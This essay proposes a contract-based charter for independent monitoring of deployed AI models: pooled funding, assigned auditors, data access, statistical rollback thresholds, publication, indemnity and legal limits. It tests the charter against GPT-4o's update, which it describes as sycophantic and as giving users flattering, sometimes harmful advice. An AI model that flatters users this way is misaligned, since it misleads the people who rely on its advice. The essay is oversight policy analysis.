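Pooled funding stops one company from punishing the monitor by cutting off its money. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for a fund to pay independent assessors recommends separate management, which also eases the antitrust problem of competitors pooling resources. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which initially had this arrangement under the Meridian Institute. The monitor would still depend on the industry as a whole, and all the companies might prefer a lenient monitor.

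The assignment clause draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), in which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Assigning auditors would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh point out that the auditors of public companies already need accreditation from an independent board under government oversight.

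Their plan has some weaknesses. If the fee is optional, the companies that most need an auditor may be the least likely to pay it. The clearinghouse would be a federal body, and the authors warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They think Congress can still give agencies a useful role in overseeing private auditors, but a politically controlled clearinghouse could assign a weak auditor to a favoured company.

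Assigning monitors to companies works only if there are several competent monitors to choose from, and so far no university monitor is operating. It could also waste what a team has learned about a company's systems, which takes time to acquire. A five-year assignment would give the team time to learn the systems and still limit how close it became to the company. Until a clearinghouse exists, a scientific academy could match monitors with companies.

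### Data and thresholds

5. Data. The company supplies daily totals for an agreed list of harms, runs the monitor's programs on its records, and lets the monitor's staff read random samples of conversations in confidence. It keeps records for at least 30 days. It reports changes to the model, its safeguards and its standing instructions before they take effect, and shares the results of its A/B tests. Employees may speak to the monitor without telling the company.
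6. Statisticians. University statisticians with no vote on the panel prepare its closed reports, which the company does not see. A team at another university repeats some of the analyses.
7. Thresholds. Before each release, the panel sets the results that would lead to questions, a rollback or a call for withdrawal. The company may comment, and it commits itself in advance to the rollback threshold.

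A monitor would need notice of every change because a study of the 2020 election didn't report Facebook's emergency changes to its algorithm. It would need the right to talk to employees because of the restrictions on OpenAI's assessors and the recent dismissals there. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Putting the right in writing would reduce that uncertainty.

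A monitor can't investigate conversations that the company has already deleted. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and said the policy carried "real costs for us with customers". Some users would object to a company keeping their data for 30 days for an outside monitor. The company could instead keep only a random sample, which would be enough to investigate common harms but not rare ones.

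Using separate statisticians keeps the panel from judging evidence it produced itself. Having a second team repeat the work follows what the Tech Policy Press proposal calls the four-eyes principle, and might catch an honest mistake before the panel asks a company to withdraw something.

The list of harms should begin with the company's own published rules. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have objected to a monitor measuring behaviour that OpenAI discouraged. For fairly common faults, the panel might consider a rollback when a behaviour is at least 50% more frequent in the new version and a 99% confidence interval rules out no change. It should then confirm the result in a fresh sample. With 50 harms to track, this second test would cut the chance of at least one false alarm per version from about 40% to about 0.5%, if it had the same 1% risk of a false alarm as the first.

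Counting won't work for rare disasters, so the panel would need another kind of threshold for single incidents. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It asks four questions:

- How far does the technique take someone beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
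- How easily can someone find it?

Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first question, since weaker models could find the same flaws. A monitor could use the scale, but it should decide for itself which scores require action, because the companies writing the scale have products to protect.

### Publication and protection

8. Publication. The monitor reports every three months, and within three days if a company rejects its advice. The company may redact personal data, narrowly defined trade secrets, and for up to 90 days the details of a flaw that attackers could use. It may not redact a conclusion. The monitor may notify a regulator at any time.
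9. Indemnity. The common fund covers legal costs and damages arising from good-faith work, and the university agrees in advance to defend its staff. The company does not close their accounts for testing its models.
10. Termination. The company may end the agreement early only for a serious breach, such as leaking users' conversations, and only after an arbitrator confirms it. Data continue to flow in the meantime, under extra security if necessary.

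These clauses would have helped Betty Dong, whose contract let a drug company block her paper and whose university's lawyers would not defend her. The redaction terms are close to what embedded evaluators already want. Desai notes that customers might mistake limited findings for approval of the whole system, so each report should also state on its first page what the monitor did not examine.

The monitor should normally warn the company before the public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an independent committee of each board receive reports from outside auditors, so the monitor should soon have senior people to warn. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the company name a senior employee to be accountable for its response and publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt. This would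 make it harder for a company to acknowledge a warning without acting on it.

The promise not to close accounts responds to a problem raised by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024). Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The termination clause covers the larger threat that a company will end the whole arrangement after an unfavorable report. Under that clause, a disagreement over findings would never count as a breach.

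### GPT-4o under the charter

OpenAI would have told the monitor about the update before 24 April and shared the A/B results. Because OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, it would have been on the panel's list, and someone would have had to measure it. If the rate had doubled as in the example, the result would have crossed the threshold, and a second sample would have confirmed it about a day later. OpenAI would then have had to delay the launch.

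That best case assumes that the panel could define sycophancy well enough for a classifier and human readers to agree. Encouraging a nervous person to apply for a job is kind, but encouraging the same person to quit a job for a hopeless business idea may do harm. Readers would disagree about many cases in between, and a vague definition would make the counts unreliable.

If the panel had missed the problem before launch, as OpenAI's own tests did, readers of random conversations might have noticed it on Friday or Saturday and recommended a rollback by Sunday. OpenAI started fixing the model late on Sunday anyway, so the monitor would have saved a day or two at most. One day matters when a model has so many users, but most of the benefit would have come from checking before launch.

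OpenAI also wanted to undo this update once it understood the problem. A harder case would be an update that made the model's advice slightly worse but that users enjoyed, and that caused no public outcry. The company could cite good ratings, and perhaps higher usage, against the monitor's count of bad advice, but it would still be bound by its promise to roll back. If it refused, the panel could publish its reasons within three days and notify the European Commission, which could start asking questions.

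### What a contract can do and what needs a law

| Issue | A contract can | Legislation would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Bind a company that signs | Require every frontier developer to take part |
| Money | Create a common fund | Impose a compulsory fee |
| Data | Open the company's own records | Require cloud hosts and app makers to open theirs |
| Halts | Commit the company to an agreed rollback | Let a regulator withdraw a model |
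| Lawsuits | Pay the monitor's costs | Limit claims by users and other third parties |
| Termination | Make it costly to leave early | Stop a company from leaving when the term ends |

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported that some respondents to its consultation wanted a safe harbour from lawsuits for researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith, and perhaps for some auditors.

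A contract could cover most of the charter, but it would leave out important parts. A court might take months to enforce a promise to roll back a model, and by then the company would probably have replaced it. The charter should therefore include a payment that falls due automatically if the company ignores an agreed threshold, and the payment should be large enough to matter to the company.

US companies are under little legal pressure to sign a charter like this. The White House accord is voluntary for now, although President Trump called it morally binding and it includes an acknowledgment that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Large customers could supply some pressure. A state government or university system that buys an AI service for hundreds of thousands of people could require the vendor to participate in the charter as a condition of renewing its contract,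 without waiting for Congress.
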